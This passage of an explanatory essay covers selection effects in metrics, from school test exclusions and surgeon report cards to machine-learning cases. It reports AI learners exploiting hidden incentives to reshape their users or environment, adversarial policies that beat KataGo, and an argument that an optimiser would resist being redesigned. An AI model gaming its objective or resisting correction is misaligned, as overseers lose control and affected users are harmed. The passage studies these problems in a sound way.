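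Schools with many special-education pupils had the most to lose, so Choi compared them with schools that had few, before and after 1999. For every additional 10 percentage points of pupils in special education, test participation among those pupils fell by 7 to 10 points. Those with the lowest past scores were the first to stop being tested. Average scores in special education improved, but the scores of the individual pupils Choi followed did not. In the Price equation, the selection term was positive and the transmission term was about zero.

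At high schools, the same 10-point difference also lowered the pupils' graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points and their employment rate at ages 25 to 29 by 1.2 points. The losses were concentrated among low-scoring pupils. These estimates depend on the assumption that schools with many and few special-education pupils would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

In 2001 the state banned most special-education exemptions, but it also introduced an alternative test for these pupils, and its results did not count toward the ratings. Choi finds that schools moved low scorers to the alternative test, so participation in the main test did not recover.

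High schools could also keep pupils out of the test by delaying them. The only test that counted for high schools came in the tenth grade, so a pupil who repeated the ninth grade or dropped out first did not lower the pass rate. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that sharp rises in the number of pupils who repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school accompanied higher tenth-grade scores and ratings. In elementary schools, low achievers were more likely to be exempt from testing or have missing scores.

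These findings cast doubt on what supporters called the "Texas Miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, pass rates on the state test rose by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the subject, and the gap between Black and White pupils narrowed from 38 points to 30. On a national assessment that did not affect the ratings, Texas pupils improved much less and racial gaps grew. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond also found elementary-school gains on the state test that did not appear on a low-stakes one. Exclusion is only one possible reason for the difference. Teachers also described intensive preparation for the state test, which would raise scores on that test more than on others even if every pupil took both.

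Some of the improvement was real. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils whose schools were at risk of falling below the minimum standard were more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned more at age 25. Schools that were already doing well and wanted a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who later completed college less often and earned less. According to Choi, a 2016 study by Deming and colleagues found no significant effect from the pressure to reach higher ratings. Both findings can be true if that study averaged over all pupils, since harm to the low scorers might be too small to show up in the average.

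### Rules about who has to take the test

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended Texas-style accountability to the whole country. To discourage schools from excluding pupils from tests, it automatically failed any school that tested fewer than 95% of them (Education Week, *Anti-Test Movement Slows to a Crawl*, 2018). The law that replaced it requires states to take low participation into account but lets them decide much of the response.

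Under the current federal rule, if a school tests fewer than 95% of its pupils, the state must reduce its achievement score to reflect at least 95% of them, according to a presentation by the Office of Elementary and Secondary Education. The simplest way to do this is to divide the number of passes by 95% of enrolment. The table applies that method to the school with 100 pupils, 76 of whom would pass.

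| Pupils left out, all of whom would fail | Pass rate among those tested | Pass rate under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 80% |
| 24 | 100% | 80% |

The school gains nothing further by excluding more than five pupils, but excluding the first five still raises the pass rate by 4 points, which may be enough for a higher rating. Scoring everyone who entered, in this case by dividing by all 100 pupils, would remove that gain too, but it would also penalise the school for every pupil who was ill.

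A participation requirement can lead a school to encourage more pupils to take a test. Brookwood High had narrowly missed the 95% participation threshold because of confusion about which pupils with special needs had to take the test. The next year, it told teachers, pupils and parents why participation mattered and raffled five MP3 players and 50 movie tickets among pupils who turned up, as Education Week (2004) reported. This is only one anecdote, so it can't establish how far the rule reduced exclusion nationally.

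Schools can also miss the threshold for reasons beyond their control. Burnette (2016) reported that New York and Colorado had tested fewer than 95% of pupils in 2015–16, as a movement of parents kept their children out of the tests. The rule depends only on the number of absent pupils, so it treats a school that sends weak pupils home the same as one whose parents object to testing.

Evidence from Chile suggests that schools can influence who takes a test without formal exemptions. *Beyond Exclusion* combines attendance records with a survey and finds that testing changed attendance by between −8 and +4 percentage points, depending on pupils' grades. Attendance fell only among younger, low-performing pupils and rose among pupils above the bottom of the grade range. Prizes, grading incentives and what schools told pupils about the test partly explained these changes, while exemption policies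 and test anxiety did not. The study proposes using machine learning to identify schools that may be gaming the test, so that officials can investigate them instead of penalising every school with low participation.

Florida tried another approach in 2002, when it began to reward schools for improvement instead of overall performance. Whether such a change removes the reason to exclude weak pupils depends on how the state measures improvement. If the state compares each pupil's score with the same pupil's earlier score, a weak pupil who learns quickly helps the school's result. If it compares the school's average with last year's, the school still benefits from leaving out weak pupils, although it has to leave out more each year to keep improving.

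### Surgeons who operate on healthier patients

Coronary bypass surgery routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rate of bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Patients could use these report cards to choose better surgeons, and surgeons had a reason to improve. But a surgeon could also get a better record by operating on patients who were less likely to die.

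The states tried to prevent this through risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those expected for patients of similar health. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better?* that this may not be enough, because surgeons usually know more about a patient than any database does. In an invented example, 4% of diabetic patients die after surgery, but a surgeon can tell that half have a 2% risk and half a 6% risk. A surgeon who accepts only the lower-risk half will have two deaths per 100 patients, compared with an expected four.

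Surgeons could have a reason to avoid sick patients even if the adjustment were complete. If good and bad surgeons differ most in how well they treat difficult cases, a bad surgeon can score much like a good one by taking easy cases. Each surgeon also performs a limited number of operations, so a few unlucky deaths can sharply lower a ranking, and a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients even when the adjustment is right on average.

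Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients that surgeons could not choose, so that they could separate better surgery from easier patients. They used elderly heart-attack patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, because almost everyone who survives long enough to reach a hospital is admitted as an emergency. They followed about 1.77 million such patients and about 970,000 elderly bypass patients from 1987 to 1994, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured how sick patients had been mainly by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

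| Change in previous year's hospital spending, 1990–1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| All bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, bypass surgery went to healthier patients than before. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimate that, because of report cards, bypass patients had been about 4 to 5% less ill before surgery.

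This happened mainly because more of the healthier patients had bypass surgery, not because surgeons turned sicker ones away. For heart-attack patients as a whole, the chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. For sicker patients, the rate hardly changed in the main comparison, though it fell by about one percentage point when Dranove and colleagues compared against only the three neighbouring states. A chess club could likewise raise its average rating by recruiting strong players and keeping its weak ones.

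The sicker patients still did worse. Compared with the change among healthier patients, their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, their death rate rose by 0.8 points, but under the other it did not change significantly.

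How the report cards led to this harm is less clear than the shift towards healthier patients. Sicker patients received less angioplasty, in which doctors widen an artery with a small balloon, although angioplasty deaths did not count on the bypass report cards. Dranove and colleagues also found longer delays before treatment, and they suggest that hospitals became more cautious about invasive procedures in general. The report cards may therefore have affected patients who never had bypass surgery.

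Earlier studies of New York had reached a much more favourable conclusion, because deaths among bypass patients fell after the state published its figures. Dranove and colleagues also found that report cards were associated with a fall of about one percentage point in bypass patients' death rate over the following year. Among all heart-attack patients, however, the death rate did not fall, and it may have risen by 0.45 points from a base of 33%. They conclude that bypass surgery looked safer because the patients who received it were healthier.

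In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

Report cards also had a benefit. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a sign of better matching between patients and hospitals. They also warn that their data cover at most the first four years, and that long-run gains could be large if poor surgeons improve or leave. Only two states adopted these report cards, so what looks like an effect of publication could come from another change in those states, but the results for sicker patients remained large when the comparison used neighbouring states.

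Officials could reduce the pressure by showing surgeons their results privately. But Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012), a blog post that summarises later work by Chen and Meinecke, suggests that both patient selection and improvements in quality occur when results are public, so keeping them private may prevent both.

### Users who leave because the system serves them badly

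An average can also improve in this way when the people who lower it leave on their own. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied machine-learning systems whose users can leave. Speech recognisers, for example, make more errors with minority accents. Speakers with those accents may stop using the system, which leaves less data from them for the next version, and it may then serve them even worse.

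Their model updates the size of each group of users once per round:

λ′ = λν(R) + b

Here λ is the expected number of users from the group in this round, and λ′ is the expected number in the next. R is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the system's predictions fit its members. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers.

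Suppose 1,000 newcomers from each of two groups arrive in every round. The system makes errors 10% of the time for the first group and 30% for the second, and the same percentage of each group leaves each round. The first group levels off at 10,000 members and the second at about 3,300. The average error rate falls from 20% in the first round, when the groups were equal in size, to 15%, although the system has not become better for anyone.

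Retraining widens the gap. Developers usually train a model to minimise the average loss over its present users, so a larger group has more influence on the next model. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two equal groups of users, at −1 and +1, and a system that must choose one number for everyone. A user's loss, R, is the squared distance from that number, and the fraction who stay is e^(−R). The best choice at first is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1.

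This fair arrangement is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best number shifts towards it. More of its members then stay and more of the others leave, which shifts the number further. Near the balance point, the update rule makes a small imbalance grow by about 10% per round. As the number approaches the larger group's position, the smaller group's loss approaches 4, and fewer than 2% of its members stay for another round.

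In a simulation with a more realistic model, the two groups again started at equal size, and one rule classified both well. In most runs, accuracy for the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising a worst-case loss instead of the average. Because the system often doesn't know who belongs to which group, the researchers consider every reweighting of the users within a certain distance of the actual mix and train the model to minimise its average loss under the worst one. The distance depends on the smallest share of users the designer wants to protect. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold η and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. With a threshold of 1, a user with a loss of 0.5 has no influence, and a user with a loss of 3 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 2.

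In the simulation, this method was stable and kept accuracy for minority users at about 80%. Even when they made up 1% of all users, accuracy for them was about 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained ten autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with different shares of African-American and Standard-American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then used these answers to simulate how the user base would change.

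The worst-case method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. The figures for Standard-American English fell slightly. This is weaker evidence than a trial with real users would be, because each worker copied tweets from an assigned group, whatever their own dialect, and people may not do what they say about staying.

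Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or university admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Someone could also feed the system false data that looks as if it came from a badly served minority, and the method would then give that data extra weight.

Another weakness of worst-case loss as an objective is that it would fall among the remaining users if the worst-served group left altogether. Similarly, in the chess club, an optimiser told to raise the lowest rating gained most by expelling the weakest player. The method helps in these experiments because training can change only the predictions, and each round of training doesn't account for who will come back. A training process that did account for this could lower the worst-case loss by driving users away.

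### When training favours changing the users

A system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that prediction becomes easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second auto-induced distributional shift, because the system itself changes the data or people it encounters.

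Such a shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, which is its purpose. But the owner of a news site wants accurate predictions for the existing readers, and would not be satisfied if accuracy rose because the unpredictable readers had left.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a system learns. A recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever their departure would raise its accuracy. This incentive stays hidden if the training method judges each prediction only by its immediate result, because the benefit comes later. They worry that a different training method can reveal the incentive even though the designer hasn't changed the objective.

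The method they mainly tested is population-based training, which developers also use for populations of game players. It trains many copies of a learning system side by side. After a fixed number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, it does the following:

1. It measures how well each learner performs.
2. It replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%.
3. It makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a learner changes at each step.

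Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and selection among learners is the outer loop. Developers normally use the outer loop to find good settings, but it also copies whatever else the successful learners have learned, including any behaviour that made their later data easier.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tasks simple enough to show whether a training method responds to the hidden incentive. They call the tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on parts of a program.

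In the first test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the first number's variance later. A learner passes if it still predicts 0 for the second number despite the later benefit.

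The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, but a learner that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers told the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to change the situation it will face next.

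Learners trained without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed. Failure was more common when selection happened more often. It was also more common in larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusual learner that gave up present reward and did well later.

The outer loop measures results over a longer period than the inner loop does, which may explain some failures, but learners sometimes failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to be in the better situation. If one learner in a group of cooperators starts to defect, it earns 0.5 at first, and the outer loop copies it. On the next step, it earns −0.5 while the remaining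 cooperators earn 0, so selection then favors the cooperators.

Further experiments supported both explanations. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that optimised total reward over the interval, learners failed only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, without an outer loop. It learned mainly to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, which the correlation can explain, but this required a particular starting point. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

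The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation no longer improves a learner's own score relative to the others, which removes the incentive for it in the outer loop. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

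### A simulated news site that loses most kinds of reader

The third experiment modelled a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender scores well if it predicts which article the user will click.

Each visit changes the user's type in two ways. The first is its loyalty, g, which affects how often users of that type return:

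g′ = g + 0.03W

Here W is the type's interest in the top article. The chance that the next visitor belongs to a given type is proportional to e^g, so raising a type's loyalty by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely to appear relative to the others. The second change raises the type's interest in the kind of article at the top by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales all the type's interests to keep their overall size fixed. The increase represents the finding that people who have seen a claim before are more likely to believe it.

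User types that see articles they like become more loyal and visit more often, which gives the recommender more chances to please them. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type, so the recommender had only one set of interests to predict.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 learners. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the four most accurate learners over the four least accurate. They left out its random changes to settings, so the two conditions differed only in selection among learners.

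Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the audience narrow faster, without any change to the score the recommenders were meant to raise. Users' interests also changed faster and more overall. The experiment can't show that selection causes the narrowing, because the simulation was built to lose most types of user even without selection.

The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that, recommenders with selection changed their audience less than those without it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can respond to the incentive. This is plausible, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of strength here, because a recommender also becomes more accurate when its audience becomes more uniform. The results also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

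Context swapping did not work in this simulation. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because each copy of the simulated news site develops its own audience, so a recommender that moves between copies has to predict readers unlike those it has learned about. In the unit tests, by contrast, every copy follows the same rules and the same behaviour is best in all of them.

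Krueger and colleagues call this simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They cite a 2014 study in which the range of items recommended to users narrowed over time, and Facebook research in which the news feed's algorithm affected how similar people's posts were almost as much as their choice of friends did. Both concern what people see. To tell whether a real service became more accurate by losing users, researchers would also need to know who left and how well the service had predicted their choices.

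## Leaving weak opponents out of self-play training

Engineers who train game-playing programs often leave out weak opponents because a program learns little from easy wins. This does no direct harm to anyone, but the program still in training may lose the ability to beat a kind of opponent it no longer plays.

In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and a learning algorithm makes the moves that led to wins more likely. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's program for the video game StarCraft II, traces the method to a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. Later programs used self-play to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go.

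The scoring in one learning algorithm shows why an agent learns little from easy wins. Ananda Kumar (2026) used this algorithm in *Alpha-Kitten* to train agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. The agent plays 16 games against the same opponent, and the algorithm scores the moves in each game by comparing its result with the group's average. If the agent wins 10 games, every move in a won game scores +0.78 and every move in a lost game scores −1.29. If it wins all 16, each result equals the average, so every move scores zero and the agent learns nothing from those games.

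### How AlphaStar chose its opponents

StarCraft II players build armies and fight in real time, and each army has strengths and weaknesses against others. AlphaStar's designers saved frozen copies of their agents throughout training. An agent could practise equally against all of them, but Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that this wasted many games on opponents that lost almost every time. They instead gave each opponent the weight

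f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Here x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent, and p is a positive number that controls how strongly the weighting favours hard opponents. The chance of meeting an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose an agent beats three opponents 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. With p = 1, it plays the first in 83% of its games and the second in 17%. With p = 2, the shares are 96% and 4%. In both cases it never plays the third, because that opponent's weight is (1 − 1)^p = 0.

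In the chess club, a player whose goal was a high win rate gained by removing the strongest opponents. AlphaStar's training left out the weakest ones instead, which lowers the agent's win rate in training but gives it more to learn from. For struggling agents, the training used the weight x(1 − x), which also excludes opponents that always beat them.

### Forgetting how to beat rock

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong if engineers delete beaten opponents. Suppose an agent trains against three opponents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. At first, the agent always plays paper, so it always beats the rock player, and the engineers delete that opponent.

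The agent does best against the two remaining players by playing scissors, which beats paper and draws with scissors. Once the agent has learned this, the paper player always loses, so the engineers delete that player too. The agent then learns to play rock.

| Opponents in training | Agent's move | Average score in training | Average score against all three | Always beats the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
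| Rock, paper, scissors | Paper | 0.50 | 0.50 | Scissors |
| Paper, scissors | Scissors | 0.75 | 0.50 | Rock |
| Scissors | Rock | 1.00 | 0.50 | Paper |

The training score has doubled, but the agent is no better against the original three opponents. It also loses every game to the paper player, which it could beat one step earlier.

AlphaStar's weighting is safer than deletion because AlphaStar keeps the frozen opponents and continues to re-estimate the agent's win rates against them. When the agent switches from paper to scissors, its score against the rock player falls from 1 to 0, so that opponent's weight rises from 0 to 1 and the two start playing again. If the agent changes its mix of moves in small enough steps, this weighting leads it to play each move a third of the time, which scores 0.5 against every opponent. Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting as an approximate way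 to raise an agent's worst result instead of its average.

They compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of StarCraft training, with one map and one type of army.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against the agent's own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards hard ones | 1273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
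| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Ignoring easy opponents added 130 rating points without any extra forgetting. Agents that played only their current version did forget, winning just 46% of games against the past version they did worst against. But their rating was only 21 points below the best, so an engineer who looked only at ratings would hardly have noticed the forgetting.

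### Opponents that specialise in finding weaknesses

Keeping old versions helps only with strategies that the agent has already met. To find new ones, AlphaStar's designers built a league with three types of agent:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play, 50% against past players under the weighting, and 15% in extra matches that included main players they had forgotten how to beat.
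- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters played against all past players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter could be useful without being a good all-round player. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a training partner who exposes a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent. If the designers had kept only the players with the best overall records, they might have removed some of the most instructive ones.

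In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The full league created almost 900 players over 44 days, and the finished program ranked above 99.8% of human players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three types of agent greatly increase the computation needed for training. AlphaStar earned its ranking in anonymous matches, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge did not directly measure whether someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

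### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches ahead before each move. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversary could learn. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

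Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule and also tested that adversary against ordinary KataGo. Search is measured in visits, the number of look-ahead steps per move.

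| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1000 |
| 4096 | 97.3% | 1000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

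One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack worked even when the researcher gave the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

The adversary's strength therefore depends on how it is measured. Someone who ranked players by their results against a range of humans would place it below amateurs and might discard it. AlphaStar's weighting with p = 1 would instead give it a weight of about 0.97, close to the maximum, because KataGo at 4096 visits wins only about 3% of games against it.

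### Do missing opponents explain the weakness?

KataGo's self-play apparently never produced a ring-building opponent often enough to matter, so the opponent was absent even though the developers had not removed it. If its absence were the whole problem, adding games against one to KataGo's training should solve it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

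In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was the KataGo developers' own training on attack positions, which they had by then extended. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo first trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. KataGo's network processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

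| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, network from May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers in the table all used some form of the ring attack. Another attacker used a new method, getting KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, and beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

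The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none of the three had stopped newly trained attackers by mid-2024. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the arms race at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4096 visits.

Part of the problem is that KataGo doesn't generalise from the attacks it has seen to the broader idea of a vulnerable ring. During the arms race, it played 18% of its training games against an attacker and learned to beat each one, but then lost to variations that human players find no harder to handle. These results count against the idea that it had simply never seen the right opponent.

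The vision transformer result makes the original network design an unlikely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may settle on a flawed way of judging groups of stones that neither side ever exposes. But they leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. Training a Go program in a league like AlphaStar's would help show which explanation is right. Both papers suggest methods of this kind, but neither tested one on Go.

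### Training against a crowd

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested the idea in two much simpler games. They trained one main agent against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting points. Every opponent stayed in the group and trained for as long as the main agent. They then froze the main agent and counted how many training steps a new attacker needed to beat it.

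In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. An attacker took almost twice as long to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents as one trained by self-play, but training the 80 opponents and the main agent took 81 times as much computation. Attackers that kept training against the agent with 80 opponents still won on average eventually, whereas attackers of self-play agents became less successful over time, perhaps because their own training was unstable.

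In the other game, Simple Push, one agent tries to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is heading for. Training against two opponents made the agent clearly more robust, but training against up to 16 didn't improve it significantly further. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies. If so, an engineer could safely drop many weak opponents as long as at least one remained for each strategy.

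### When pruning pays

Engineers remove weak opponents partly because they make it hard to compare candidate programs. *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games* (Cauwet and Teytaud, 2018) points out that if two programs both beat a weak opponent nearly every time, it takes a great many games to tell which is better. Cauwet and Teytaud compared training against a fixed, random opponent with training that replaced the opponent whenever a better strategy appeared. The strategy trained against ever-better opponents won 97% of its games against the other in the card game Cheat, but lost 80% in one version of Guess Who. They trained each strategy only once, for 24 hours, so these results show that either method can produce the better strategy, but not how often each does.

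Keeping weak opponents in training can also make a program worse against strong ones. Ananda Kumar found that agents that kept practising against fixed outside opponents were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents in the tests, including a random player and two language models. But these agents finished 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff against other trained agents. An engineer who expected the program to face only well-trained rivals would have had good reason to leave outside opponents out of its training.

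It isn't always clear which opponents are weak, though. In a tournament among 50 of the agents, one ranked first by games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten. Among the top 20, 15% of the possible groups of three formed a circle in which each agent beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Removing the lowest-rated agent from such a circle leaves one of the other two with no opponent in the group that could beat it.

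*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a league of fixed size, but also plays against deliberately flawed players and old versions of itself. These extra games are meant to teach it to exploit opponents' mistakes, which it can't practise if it plays only opponents that rarely make any.

Removing weak opponents is easier to defend when the remaining agents will never have to play against them. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that solve mathematical problems, along with "optimizer agents", which are prompts that tell a language model how to improve those programs. Each optimizer gains or loses Elo points depending on whether its programs score better than its rivals' programs. The system keeps at most 50 active optimizers and can remove weaker ones as new ones arrive.

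Here the final test is a mathematical score, such as the total radius of 26 circles packed into a square, so an optimizer doesn't need to retain the ability to beat a deleted rival. Selection also seems to help. On a problem of arranging points in 11 dimensions, the full system's best score averaged 0.963, compared with 0.811 when all optimizers kept the same rating and 0.568 with a fixed pool of 50. But on circle packing, the full system and the fixed pool were almost equal, at 0.987 and 0.988. Liu and colleagues ran each variant three times, but none of the variants isolated the effect of removing weak optimizers.

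If the system discards a weak optimizer, it could lose an idea that would have become useful later. Liu and colleagues guard against this by keeping an archive of different kinds of optimizer as well as the best ones, and by drawing optimizers at random so that low-ranked ones can return. However, the draw strongly favours the top ranks. At one of their settings, if all 50 optimizers were candidates, the highest-ranked would get about 57% of the draws and the tenth-ranked about 0.03%.

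## Language-model agents that know what was meant

A language model can usually explain what the writer of an instruction wants, which beetles, hens and Go programs cannot do. Given the instruction "raise the club's average rating", it can usually explain that the writer wants the members to play better chess and that expelling the beginners would not achieve that. This supports a strong objection to the example. A system would have to understand people well to carry out a harmful plan in the real world, and a system with that understanding would recognize that nobody wanted the plan.

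### A machine too clever for its own mistake

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes this objection at length. The title refers to a scenario in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In a similar scenario, a machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the machine in these scenarios is supposed to be superintelligent.

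The argument has four steps:

1. An AI able to overpower humanity would know that its own reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip conflicts with their intentions and must result from a design error.
3. The scenario continues only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. It would then be treating its own conclusion as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
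4. No coherent system could follow that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes. Loosemore expects the AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

Loosemore joined an older dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

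### Why understanding might not help

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" gives the best-known answer to this kind of objection. An AI may fully understand what its makers wanted, but this changes its behaviour only if they have already built it to act on that understanding. No reader exists apart from the AI's code to interpret that code. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Loosemore quotes, says that people who disagree tend to picture such a reader, a "ghost-in-the-machine" that receives the code as a set of instructions and can reinterpret them kindly if the programmer has made a mistake.

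Loosemore's argument fails in the chess club example. Even if the optimiser correctly predicts that the designer would be horrified to see the weakest player expelled, the expulsion still raises the average rating, because the designer's horror isn't one of the ratings. If the optimiser doubts its reasoning, it may recount the players and recalculate the average, but it will get the same answer because its calculation was right. It has made no factual error, so no contradiction would lead it to redesign itself. If it judged a redesign by its present objective, it would prefer to stay as it is, since removing players raises the average much faster than coaching them does.

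Loosemore's argument applies better to an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers mean. Such an AI would be irrational to ignore their protest, because the protest is evidence that it has misjudged its goal. But the argument can't show that every clever AI has this goal.

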